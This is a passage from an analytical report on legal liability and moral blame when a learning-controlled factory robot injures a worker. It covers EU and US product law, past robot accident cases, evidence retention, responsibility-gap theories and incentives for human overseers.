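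The worker can claim against the robot's manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, such as the learned controller. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions, so the fleet software probably counts. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer, which will matter for the many robots made in China. If several firms are liable for the same damage, any of them may have to pay for all of it and can then recover shares from the others under national law.

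The employer's mistake with the scanner doesn't reduce what the suppliers owe her, but her own fault may. No contract can limit her claim. A robot manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small software firm, but that affects only which firm pays. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business. A manufacturer that builds such software into a robot should still answer for the robot.

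The integrator's liability depends on what it did. If it added a gripper and safeguards to a bare robot arm, it made a machine and is a manufacturer. If it only drew routes for a finished mobile robot, it can argue that it sold a service, in which case the worker would have to prove that the integrator planned the 50 cm gap carelessly.

### Control after the sale

Manufacturers have long been able to escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. Article 11 keeps this defence but removes it for software and updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises an update, or is able to supply one. It can therefore be liable for sending a bad update or for failing to send one that the robot needed to stay safe.

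A manufacturer can also plead that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of sale or while it still controlled the product, didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Suppliers of learned controllers will probably want to use this defence, because nobody can list everything a large network might do. But the supplier has to prove that nobody could have discovered the specific behaviour that caused the harm. If a robot swings out in 3% of difficult approaches, a supplier that tested 300 of them would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of never seeing it. The defence is more plausible for a movement that depends on a rare combination of lighting, load and floor. Member states may keep existing laws that deny the defence, or deny it for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it.

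### When a change makes someone else the manufacturer

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. For robots, the European Union's Machinery Regulation counts a modification as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The modification must also require either new protective equipment that involves changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

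| Change to the door-line robot | Substantial modification? | Who is likely to answer as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer releases or authorises an overnight update | Probably not, because the manufacturer planned it | The original manufacturer, which kept control |
| The employer shortens the scanner field within a range the manual allows | No, because the manufacturer foresaw it | The original manufacturer; the employer answers under safety law |
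| An integrator mounts an arm on the robot, which then needs more scanners and new safety logic | Yes, unless the manufacturer planned for it | The integrator, except for defects in parts the change didn't affect |
| The employer installs another firm's learned controller and needs no new safeguards | Probably not | The new controller's supplier, for its software |

The last row shows how much the test depends on safeguards. A plant could replace the software that chooses every movement without making a substantial modification, although bolting on an arm would count as one. The worker would still have someone to sue, because the new software is itself a product.

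An employer that substantially modifies a robot must meet the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation, including a new conformity assessment. It is less clear whether the employer also becomes liable as a manufacturer if it modified the robot for its own use. The liability directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product that hasn't previously been on the market, and this robot was on the market before the employer modified it. A court would probably treat the modified robot as a new product, but the employer could argue from the definition that it isn't liable as a manufacturer.

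A robot that keeps learning at the plant could change without anyone modifying it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem under the AI Act, which has its own definition of substantial modification. It concludes that high-risk AI agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. The paper covers all kinds of software agents and predates the 2026 amendments, which took machinery out of most of the Act. The liability directive deals with injuries more simply. A court assessing whether the robot is defective must consider its ability to learn, so the manufacturer can't easily avoid responsibility for what the robot learns after it is sold.

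### Evidence that only the supplier has

The worker doesn't have the robot's software and couldn't understand it if she did. Once she presents enough to make her claim plausible, Article 9 of the new directive requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The form matters for a learned controller, because the defendant could technically comply by handing over a file of several billion numbers that she couldn't interpret. A list of the robot's commands beside the camera images would be much more useful.

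The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose evidence it is required to disclose. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

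On the door line, an "obvious malfunction" would be hard to establish, because the supplier would say the robot is meant to try new angles. A breach of a safety rule seems easier to establish. Under the Machinery Regulation, the control system of an autonomous machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. If the marked route defined that space, a 45 cm swing towards the rack may have broken the rule. The supplier would reply that a network that stopped learning before delivery isn't self-evolving, and whether that is correct remains an open question.

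The directive has another presumption for complex products. If the defect, the causal link or both are still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the court must presume them when the worker shows that they are likely. This should help considerably in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced, but may help less in Ireland, where a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not.

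Some courts had already moved in this direction. In the 2015 Boston Scientific case, described in Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's highest court ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group had an unusually high failure rate, so the patient didn't have to prove that the individual device was faulty. The worker could try the same argument if several of the other nineteen robots also began to swing out after the update, although judges may be more willing to relax the rules for an implant that keeps someone alive.

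None of this helps with claims based on carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with rules on disclosure and presumptions for fault claims involving AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and that no successor has appeared. A claim that the integrator planned the route carelessly therefore depends on ordinary national law, even though it may need the same evidence as the product claim.

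### The factory's own losses

The factory cannot claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can, not companies. Article 6 also excludes damage to the defective robot itself and to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the robot wrecks the rack and stops the line for a day, the factory has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law. The worker could claim for a phone in her pocket, provided she didn't use it only for work.

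An insurer that has paid the worker may be able to take over her claim, so the directive does let one business recover money from another, but only for her injury. Recovery for lost production still depends on the contract, including the caps and indemnities that the plant accepted when it bought or rented the robot.

American courts likewise tend to keep purely financial losses out of product liability. In *FitzThors Engineering Inc v Kuka Robotics Corp* (2026), an integrator had agreed to help Shaw Industries automate its manufacturing processes, and Shaw required it to deliver several automated guided vehicles. After a dispute over the sale of the machinery, the integrator sued Kuka, the robot maker, for fraud. The judge granted the defendants judgment without trial on part of the case and refused it on the rest. Fraud is difficult to prove, and a buyer that negotiated clear performance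 terms would have less need to claim it.

### Design and warning claims in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. A worker who claims that a robot was defectively designed may have to show that the robot was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Many states also require her to identify a reasonable alternative design.

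This requirement may be easier to meet for a learned controller than it sounds, because the worker doesn't have to explain how to retrain the network. She can propose a fixed limit in the machine controller that rejects any movement more than 15 cm from the marked route, which would have prevented the accident whatever movement the network commanded. The supplier could answer that such a limit would stop the robot from getting round obstacles, and a jury could then weigh the two designs.

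A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the supplier should have told people. The vendor could have warned the plant that the new version made wider movements and that side fields shorter than 40 cm were no longer safe. Suppliers often argue that warning the employer is enough, because a professional buyer can be expected to pass the warning on, and many states accept this if it was reasonable for the supplier to rely on the employer. On the door line, the vendor warned nobody. The worker would still have to show that a warning would have made a difference, which would be hard if the employer had ignored earlier warnings.

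In many states, the maker of a bare robot arm has some protection, because the supplier of a sound component isn't liable for a dangerous finished product unless it took a substantial part in designing that product. This puts more of the responsibility on integrators, which are often much smaller firms than the robot makers.

States also differ in how they treat an employer's fault. Michigan lets the jury assign fault to an employer that nobody can sue, and the manufacturer pays only its own share. In the earlier example of a $2 million award, a manufacturer that was 40% to blame would pay $800,000, whereas under the European directive it would owe the worker the full $2 million. The Michigan rule is fairer to the manufacturer, but the injured worker bears whatever part of the employer's share workers' compensation has not covered.

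### Robert Williams at Ford

Robert Williams, aged 25, died on 25 January 1979 at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant stored castings in tall racks, and driverless vehicles weighing about a ton moved along the racks to fetch them. Williams had climbed into the racks to retrieve parts by hand when one of the vehicles struck him from behind. The system came from Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton.

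His family alleged in *Williams v. Litton Systems* that the supplier had negligently designed the system and failed to warn of the danger of working inside it. In 1983 a jury awarded the family $10 million. Litton later settled for an undisclosed sum without admitting negligence. It also sought reimbursement from Ford, a dispute that reached the Michigan Supreme Court in 1989.

Litton and Ford each controlled safeguards that might have saved the worker. Litton could have designed the vehicles to detect a person or give a warning, and Ford could have required workers to shut the system down before climbing in. Workers' compensation protected Ford from the family's claim, so we can't tell from the award against Litton how the jury would have divided the blame between the two firms.

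### Wanda Holbrook at Ventra Ionia

Wanda Holbrook maintained robots at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts plant in Michigan. On 7 July 2015, she was working on one robot when another entered her work area and crushed her head, according to *It Wasn't Me* (2019), an account by the law firm Butler Snow. Nextgov's *A Rogue Robot is Blamed For Human Colleague’s Gruesome Death* (2017) reports that her husband sued Prodomax, Flex-N-Gate, FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric in March 2017.

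He alleged that the robot came from a different section of the line and took her by surprise in section 140, according to IBTimes UK's *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory*. His theory of the defect, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, was that the robot should never have been able to reach her and that the accident itself proved the safety systems had failed. This is a natural inference, but it doesn't show which firm's system failed, and much of the litigation was about that question.

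One robot maker sent an engineer to an informal inspection of the site, and he found none of the company's robots near the accident. The company used his affidavit to seek an early judgment, over the husband's objection. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* records that a robot maker, apparently the same one, left the case in August 2019 because none of its machines were involved. A list of the robots on the line, with their makers and serial numbers, might have saved both sides nearly two and a half years of litigation.

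In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, in the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the employer, argued that workers' compensation law barred the claim against it. The judge first rejected this argument, but Law360 reports that in September 2021 she released the company from the case because state law blocked the husband's negligence claims.

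In another ruling that month she held that software is a product. *Software Liability* (2022), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, points out that American courts have largely held the opposite and that the decision may be an outlier. The new European directive defines software as a product, but American workers may have to argue the point state by state.

Prodomax, which had built the assembly lines, reached a confidential settlement with the husband midway through the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Whose Wife Was Killed by Factory Robot Settles Mid-Trial*. As a result, no jury decided whether the line was defective. By the husband's account, the safeguard that should have kept a robot out of a section where someone was working failed. The builder of the line would normally design that safeguard, while the employer would control how technicians entered the section and whether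 they locked out the neighbouring robots.

### The claim against Tesla and FANUC

Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued Tesla and FANUC in 2025 over an injury at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, in July 2023. He alleges that while he was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot, the engineer tried to remove a motor near its base and the arm suddenly released, striking Hinterdobler and knocking him unconscious. In the complaint, he attributes the force partly to a counterbalance of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes). He seeks $51 million.

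These are allegations, and nobody seems to have reported a verdict or settlement. If his account is right, the missing safeguard was a way to hold the arm or release its stored energy before anyone removed the motor. FANUC controlled the robot's design and maintenance instructions, while Tesla controlled the work that day, including whether anyone followed those instructions. If workers' compensation law protects Tesla, the robot maker would again be the more important defendant.

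In all three cases the injured person was in a place that people enter to fix or work around a machine, and the dispute was about physical safeguards and procedures. None appears to have depended on which movement a learned controller selected, so courts have had little chance to consider the replies the door-line software supplier would make.

### The records behind one accident

Witnesses to the door-line accident could describe the robot's swing, but the records were needed to establish why the scanner reacted so late and what the supervisor had done. Times in this timeline are measured from the moment the robot reached the worker's foot.

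| Time | What happened | Where the record is | What people might conclude without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | A maintenance worker shortened the scanner's side field | Safety controller's settings log | The manufacturer supplied a scanner that reacts too late |
| 8 hours before | The robot installed the new version | Robot's version log | The robot had always moved this way |
| 23 seconds before | The robot paused short of its station and asked for help | Fleet software | The robot gave no sign of trouble |
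| 6 seconds before | The supervisor selected "continue" | Fleet software | The robot resumed by itself |
| 0.7 seconds before | The learned controller began the swing | Log of its commands and sensor data | A wheel or motor failed |
| 0.2 seconds before | The scanner detected her foot and the safety controller ordered a stop | Safety controller's event log | The scanner missed her |
| 0 | The brakes came on as the robot reached her | Motor data | The brakes may have been slow |
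| 1.5 seconds after | A co-worker pressed the red button | Safety controller's event log | Nobody tried to stop it |

Suppose the safety controller keeps only its last thousand log entries, so the record of the employer's change to the settings is lost. The remaining records show that the scanner reacted at 10 cm on a robot that needs 20 cm to stop, which looks like a design defect. In Europe the worker would still receive her compensation from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would struggle to recover any of it from the employer. In Michigan the jury might assign the manufacturer far too large a share of the fault.

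If the fleet software's records are missing instead, the learned controller seems to have tried again by itself, when in fact it had stopped and the supervisor had told it to continue. He may have had good reason, since his display didn't show the rack, but the investigators won't know to ask him about the command.

A record can also mislead if the clocks are set differently. If the fleet software's clock ran ten seconds fast, the supervisor's command would appear four seconds after the injury, as if he had sent the robot on while it was crushing someone's foot. A plant should therefore synchronise its clocks routinely and, after an accident, check each one before anyone resets the equipment.

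Even a complete log from a learned controller shows only what it received and commanded, not why it issued those commands. To test whether the update was to blame, an expert needs the recorded images and exact copies of the controller's software from before and after the update. Logs also may not show a physical bypass, such as tape over a sensor or two joined wires, so investigators should photograph the robot before anyone repairs it.

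### What the law requires firms to keep

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software and of changes to the software or its configuration. This requirement should cover the scanner setting and the overnight update. Machines must also be able, at any time, to identify the software they need to operate safely. The rules on how long to keep data are narrower.

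| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, control systems in general | A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour | Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
| AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs under the provider's control | Six months |
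| AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs under the deployer's control | Six months |

The learned controller's command to swing towards the rack could fall outside both machinery rules, because it was part of a delivery and not a safety decision. So could the supervisor's "continue", unless "intervention" includes an ordinary command. If neither rule covers these commands, the timeline would lack two of its most informative lines unless the supplier had chosen to record them.

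The periods also do not match the time allowed for claims. Under the liability directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. A supplier that deletes safety data after one year may have complied with the Machinery Regulation and still destroyed evidence she needs. A court might not then presume a defect, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. Her lawyer should therefore ask every firm, within days of the accident, to preserve its records.

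The Machinery Regulation adds that both kinds of log exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so a supplier could argue that an injured worker has no right to them. The better reading is probably that this wording limits only the purpose for which machines must create the logs, and doesn't prevent a court from ordering disclosure of logs that exist, but nobody has tested this. The duty to disclose binds only the defendant, so if the employer holds the logs and isn't part of the case, the worker has to rely on national procedure to get them.

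Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Since the 2026 amendments, neither article applies directly to AI in machinery, but by August 2028 the Commission must add machinery rules that reflect both.

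*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. This is accurate for the manufacturer's logs but not for the employer's, because the instruction to the Commission omits the article that requires deployers to keep their logs. The fleet software's record of the supervisor's command may be stored on the employer's own server, where no equivalent duty will protect it.

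Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the removal of machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, arguing that workers can die if AI that protects them fails. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, is more cautious and expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes. The evidence available after an accident will depend largely on whether the new rules cover only AI with a safety function. If they do, investigators may have excellent records from the robot's scanner system but none from the software that steered it into the worker's foot.

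A plant can avoid much of this through its purchase contract. The contract could require the supplier to record the learned controller's inputs and commands, keep every version it has installed, and hand over both after an accident. Storing everything for years would be expensive, since cameras on twenty robots produce a lot of data. The robots could instead overwrite routine footage after a few days and automatically save the minute before and after any stop, collision or human command. The contract should also require that the settings and version logs be kept for at least ten years, because the right to claim under the directive normally lasts that long after the robot first went on sale.

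## Whether blame falls on the right people

The door-line robot was waiting for help when the supervisor selected "continue". Six seconds later, it crushed the worker's foot. The supervisor couldn't see the rack on his display, and nobody had told him about the overnight update or the shortened scanner field. The worker can get compensation without anyone settling whether the supervisor deserves blame, but his manager will want to know, and the worker probably will too.

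Some writers on automation fear that when a learning machine hurts someone, nobody can fairly be blamed. Others fear that people will blame whoever was closest to the machine.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that no one can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

1. A person is fairly to blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
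2. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular situation, so nobody has enough control over it.
3. Therefore nobody is fairly to blame for what it does.

The first premise fits how people treat ordinary machines. In Matthias's account, the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

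Matthias gives two reasons for the second premise. A neural network stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read, and some machines keep learning after delivery. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so an error doesn't show that anyone did a bad job.

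Only half of this applies to the door-line robot. Its network is unreadable, but it stopped learning before delivery, so the supplier could test the exact version that would run in the plant.

The bigger problem is that "predict" can refer to the exact movement or to the general risk. Anyone could have known that a robot trying new angles beside a rack would sometimes move towards it, and that people stand at racks, even though nobody could have known that it would swing 45 cm towards the rack at that moment. The integrator, employer and supplier could all have chosen differently without understanding the network. The integrator chose the gap beside the rack, the employer chose the scanner field and the number of robots per supervisor, and the supplier chose to update the software without a warning.

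Matthias partly anticipates this reply. In a footnote he accepts that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point". He is right that taking a risk differs from causing an injury, since two plants can be equally careless and only one hurt somebody. Still, a driver who runs a red light can't predict whom she will hit, and nobody thinks this excuses her. The same reasoning seems enough to blame several people on the door line.

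### When everyone was careful

Matthias's argument is stronger if everybody has done their job. Suppose the integrator had left 80 cm, the supplier had run thousands of trials, the plant had tried the new version on one robot first, and nobody had touched the scanner. If the robot still injured someone through a movement that no test had revealed, there might be nobody to blame.

Cases where it is hard to say who did wrong should be rare in an ordinary plant, because the scanner and safety controller that limit the robot don't learn. They would be more common with a humanoid that relies on a trained network to decide how to stop. If the maker disclosed that the network is wrong once in 10,000 stops, and the plant reasonably accepted that, it is hard to say who did wrong when the robot falls on somebody.

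Blame can also seem too small for the harm when many people share it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that no single party has complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame one individual. Several people can still each be partly at fault. But leaving a setting unlocked is a small mistake, and a crushed foot seems to call for more blame than any of the small mistakes behind it deserves. Large organisations had this problem long before they used learning machines.

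### Paying without blaming

An injured person can be owed money even if nobody did anything wrong. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay. He says no one is responsible, and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Workers' compensation, which Germany has had since the 1880s, spreads the cost of factory injuries in much the same way. Matthias's fear that learning machines threaten the foundation of liability in law therefore looks exaggerated. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law separated them long ago.

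According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), some writers, known as deflationists, conclude that existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. That seems right for compensation, but a worker with a crushed foot may also want an explanation and some assurance that the next person at the rack won't be hurt the same way.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps that the term "responsibility gap" covers. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain what happened, even to themselves. In a public accountability gap, the authorities can't get an explanation from those people. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and run a system don't feel obliged to prevent harm.

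Insurance closes none of these gaps, and it could widen the last one if it makes injuries cost the firm little. Good records help with both kinds of explanation. The active responsibility gap matters most to a plant because it takes effect before anyone gets hurt.

Others look for a kind of responsibility that doesn't require fault. *The Accountability Horizon* describes Goetze's proposal that people can take vicarious responsibility for a system they are closely connected to, and Tigard's forward-looking proposal, which focuses on correcting the problem. An employer that had been careful might still owe the worker an apology and a wider aisle, much as a parent apologises for a window that a child broke. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), no proposed solution to the moral version of the gap has won much agreement.

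The philosopher John Danaher has written about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused but can't find a suitable target. They may then settle for an unsuitable one.

### The human who absorbs the impact

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

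One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium melted.

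Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found wider causes, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the coverage focused much less on the designers who gave them misleading instruments and the managers who let a clogging problem continue for weeks.

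Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. She therefore deserved some of the blame, but may still have received far too much of it.

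Elish chose these well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it holds. Cases of injury by industrial robots suggest a narrower version of it. Firms usually pay, as Litton and Ajin did, because they have the money. Individual workers are more likely to be disciplined than to pay, like the Ajin operator dismissed for skipping a lock. The door-line supervisor probably won't have to pay the injured worker, but he could easily be dismissed.

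*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly predicts that if a hospital's AI chatbot recommends a drug that a patient shouldn't take, people will blame the nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot.

### What the overseer is for

Law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person is supposed to do. That person might correct errors, keep things running in an emergency, explain decisions or take responsibility for them. They want lawmakers to choose among such roles and then regulate the person and machine together, since the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. Verfassungsblog (2025) uses their phrase "warm bodies" to warn that humans sometimes contribute little more than their presence.

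The door-line supervisor has at least two conflicting jobs. If he is there to keep deliveries moving, selecting "continue" is normally the right response to a stalled robot. If he is there to catch errors, he should first find out why it stalled, and he needs to see the rack to do that. The plant apparently never told him which job came first, but after an injury everyone will assume it was catching errors.

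A plant could check this in advance. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't really exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. The supervisor had the authority to refuse the robot's request, but he had almost no evidence. He gave his command 17 seconds after the request, which is enough time only if the request comes with a camera image.

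Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which no longer applies directly to machinery, comes closer to specifying the human overseer's job than most laws do. Overseers must be able to stop the system, understand its limits and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it. These duties fall on firms, so the Act doesn't penalize individual overseers. Bauer reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a firm can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output.

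Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act gives developers and users ample discretion and so relies on local human judgement. Perez reviewed roughly 130 sources, including Melanie Fink's forthcoming chapter on Article 14, and found that research on oversight has studied people's roles but has not treated the stop itself as something for the law to design.

### Meaningful human control

If having a person present isn't enough, there must be a way to tell whether that person has real control or is only listed on a rota. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out.

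The tracking condition requires the people and machines together to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour and possible effects can be traced to at least one designer or user who has a proper moral and technical understanding of them.

On the door line, the most important reason is that somebody is standing at the rack. With the original scanner field, the robot would have stopped because her foot was there, so the system tracked that reason without the supervisor doing anything. After the field was shortened, the system no longer tracked it, though the robots still responded to late deliveries. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) cautions that tracking isn't neutral between values, and a plant's robots can track the manager's reasons very well and the worker's hardly at all.

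Nobody in the plant satisfies the tracing condition. The supervisor understands that a robot can hurt someone, but not how the new version moves when it can't reach its station. An engineer at the software supplier may understand how it moves but has never seen the rack. Neither knows what the other knows, so neither has control. Appointing a manager wouldn't be enough by itself. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), tracing fails if the manager "neither understands nor can change the system". A safety engineer who had tried the new version beside station four and could reject it would probably satisfy the condition.

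Adding robots makes only one of the two conditions harder to meet. All twenty run the same software, so a supervisor who understands how one robot behaves understands them all. But he would also need to know what is happening around each robot, and he can't watch twenty racks at once. A larger fleet therefore needs better automatic tracking more than it needs a better-trained supervisor.

The tracing condition doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Researchers have started to apply both conditions to real users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites interviews with 103 people who use Tesla's driver-assistance features, and suggests asking users of other systems when they think a human has to approve an action. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares how much control drivers feel they have with how they actually drive.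 A plant could do something similar by asking each supervisor what a robot will do after they select "continue", then checking the answer in an empty aisle.

### Whom people blame in experiments

The experiments on blame mostly use short written stories. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), 513 people read about a human, a company or a robot whose action risked serious harm. The stories differed in whether the agent knew of the risk and whether harm followed. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less. They blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't, possibly because people start looking for a responsible human once somebody is hurt.

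That experiment had one agent per story, so participants didn't have to divide blame between a robot and its overseer. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) came closer to testing this, with stories in which a human and a car shared control and a pedestrian died. In one study, 973 Americans judged the human in the car and either the car itself, its company or its programmer. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine, but they blamed the machine less when both made mistakes.

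The door-line accident is of this second kind, because the robot swung out and the supervisor had told it to continue. If people judge it as they judged the cars, they will blame the robot's makers too little.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes how dairy staff in five roles, from production line worker to chief financial officer, judged a control-room operator in three hypothetical faults. In one, the operator immediately obeyed an alert and started a cleaning process, which led to losses. The control-room operator who took part in the study thought this was mostly correct and gave him little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought it was wrong and held him fully responsible, and the production worker largely agreed with the supervisor.

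The researchers compared these opinions with a calculated share of responsibility. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains the method, which estimates how much a person's own choices affect the outcome beyond what the automation determines. An operator who always obeys the alert adds nothing, so his calculated share is zero, but the staff tended to give him a high one.

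This experiment is the most relevant to a factory and also the smallest, with only a handful of people at one plant. The calculation measures how much influence someone had, which isn't always how much he should have used. A supervisor who selected "continue" every time without looking would also have a share of about zero, but he would deserve some blame for not looking.

People may also blame too narrowly. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people credited good outcomes to a larger group than they blamed for bad ones. If the robots raise output, for example, the whole engineering department will probably get the credit, but if a robot injures someone, fewer people will probably be blamed.

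### Do penalties make overseers careful?

A plant that wants its supervisor to look before he selects "continue" could threaten to punish him for accidents. Two economic models from 2026 are relevant to this approach, but neither shows that heavier penalties on individual overseers weaken oversight.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies pay. People check an AI assistant's work, and their employer sees the final result but not how hard they tried. The result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the person misses it. If the AI errs with probability p, a proper check catches an error with probability q, and checking costs the person c in effort, then checking is worth her while only if the reward for a correct result is at least

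B = c/(pq)

Suppose a check costs the supervisor effort worth $0.50 and catches 80% of errors.

| How often the AI makes an error | Reward needed for each correct result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $62.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $6,250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $625,000 |

As the AI improves, the reward grows without limit, and the employer has to pay it almost every time because almost every result is correct. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

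In the simple formula, charging the supervisor $6,250 for each miss has the same effect as paying him $6,250 for each success, and it seems cheaper for the employer. But hardly any supervisor could pay $625,000, and once a penalty exceeds what he owns, raising it further has no effect. A heavy penalty may also lead him to hide near misses that the plant needs to know about, or to refuse every doubtful request until his manager tells him to stop causing delays. The formula leaves out these effects, which could plausibly make oversight worse.

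A plant can avoid much of the problem by testing its supervisors with staged faults. If one request in 100 is a staged fault, a $62.50 bonus for catching it is enough, however good the robots become. The plant would pay the bonus on fewer than one request in 100, an average of 50 cents per request.

Bauer models penalties on firms that sell AI-assisted work and promise that capable people will step in when the AI fails. Clients can't see whether such people exist. A firm can prove they do by promising to pay heavily if the work fails, because a firm without capable people couldn't afford to make that promise. If clients can prove only 85% of failures, the firm has to promise at least 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times the loss to compensate them fully on average.

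English courts enforce an agreed penalty above the actual loss only if it isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes they would recognise an interest in keeping capable overseers available, but only where promises to pay such penalties distinguish firms that have these overseers from firms that don't. Firms' expectations then become self-reinforcing. In his calibration for England, the enforceable amount falls to the loss alone if firms expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the loss, and rises to four times the loss if they expect more. At the lower level, a promise doesn't show whether a firm has capable overseers, so clients won't pay extra for them and firms stop maintaining them.

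In Bauer's model, oversight decays when the penalties courts will enforce are too low. Bauer based the numbers on legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. He also runs a compliance firm. At most, the model supports larger penalties on companies, and it gives no reason to impose them on the person at the screen.

### Four remedies

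| Remedy | Who answers for the door-line accident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal duties for overseers | The supervisor | Punishes him for what he couldn't see |
| Duties matched to actual control | Each person for the part they could change | A firm can reduce duties by giving nobody control |
| Strict liability for firms | The employer, the supplier or both | Pays for the injury without explaining it |
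| A named senior owner | One executive | The name may be all that changes |

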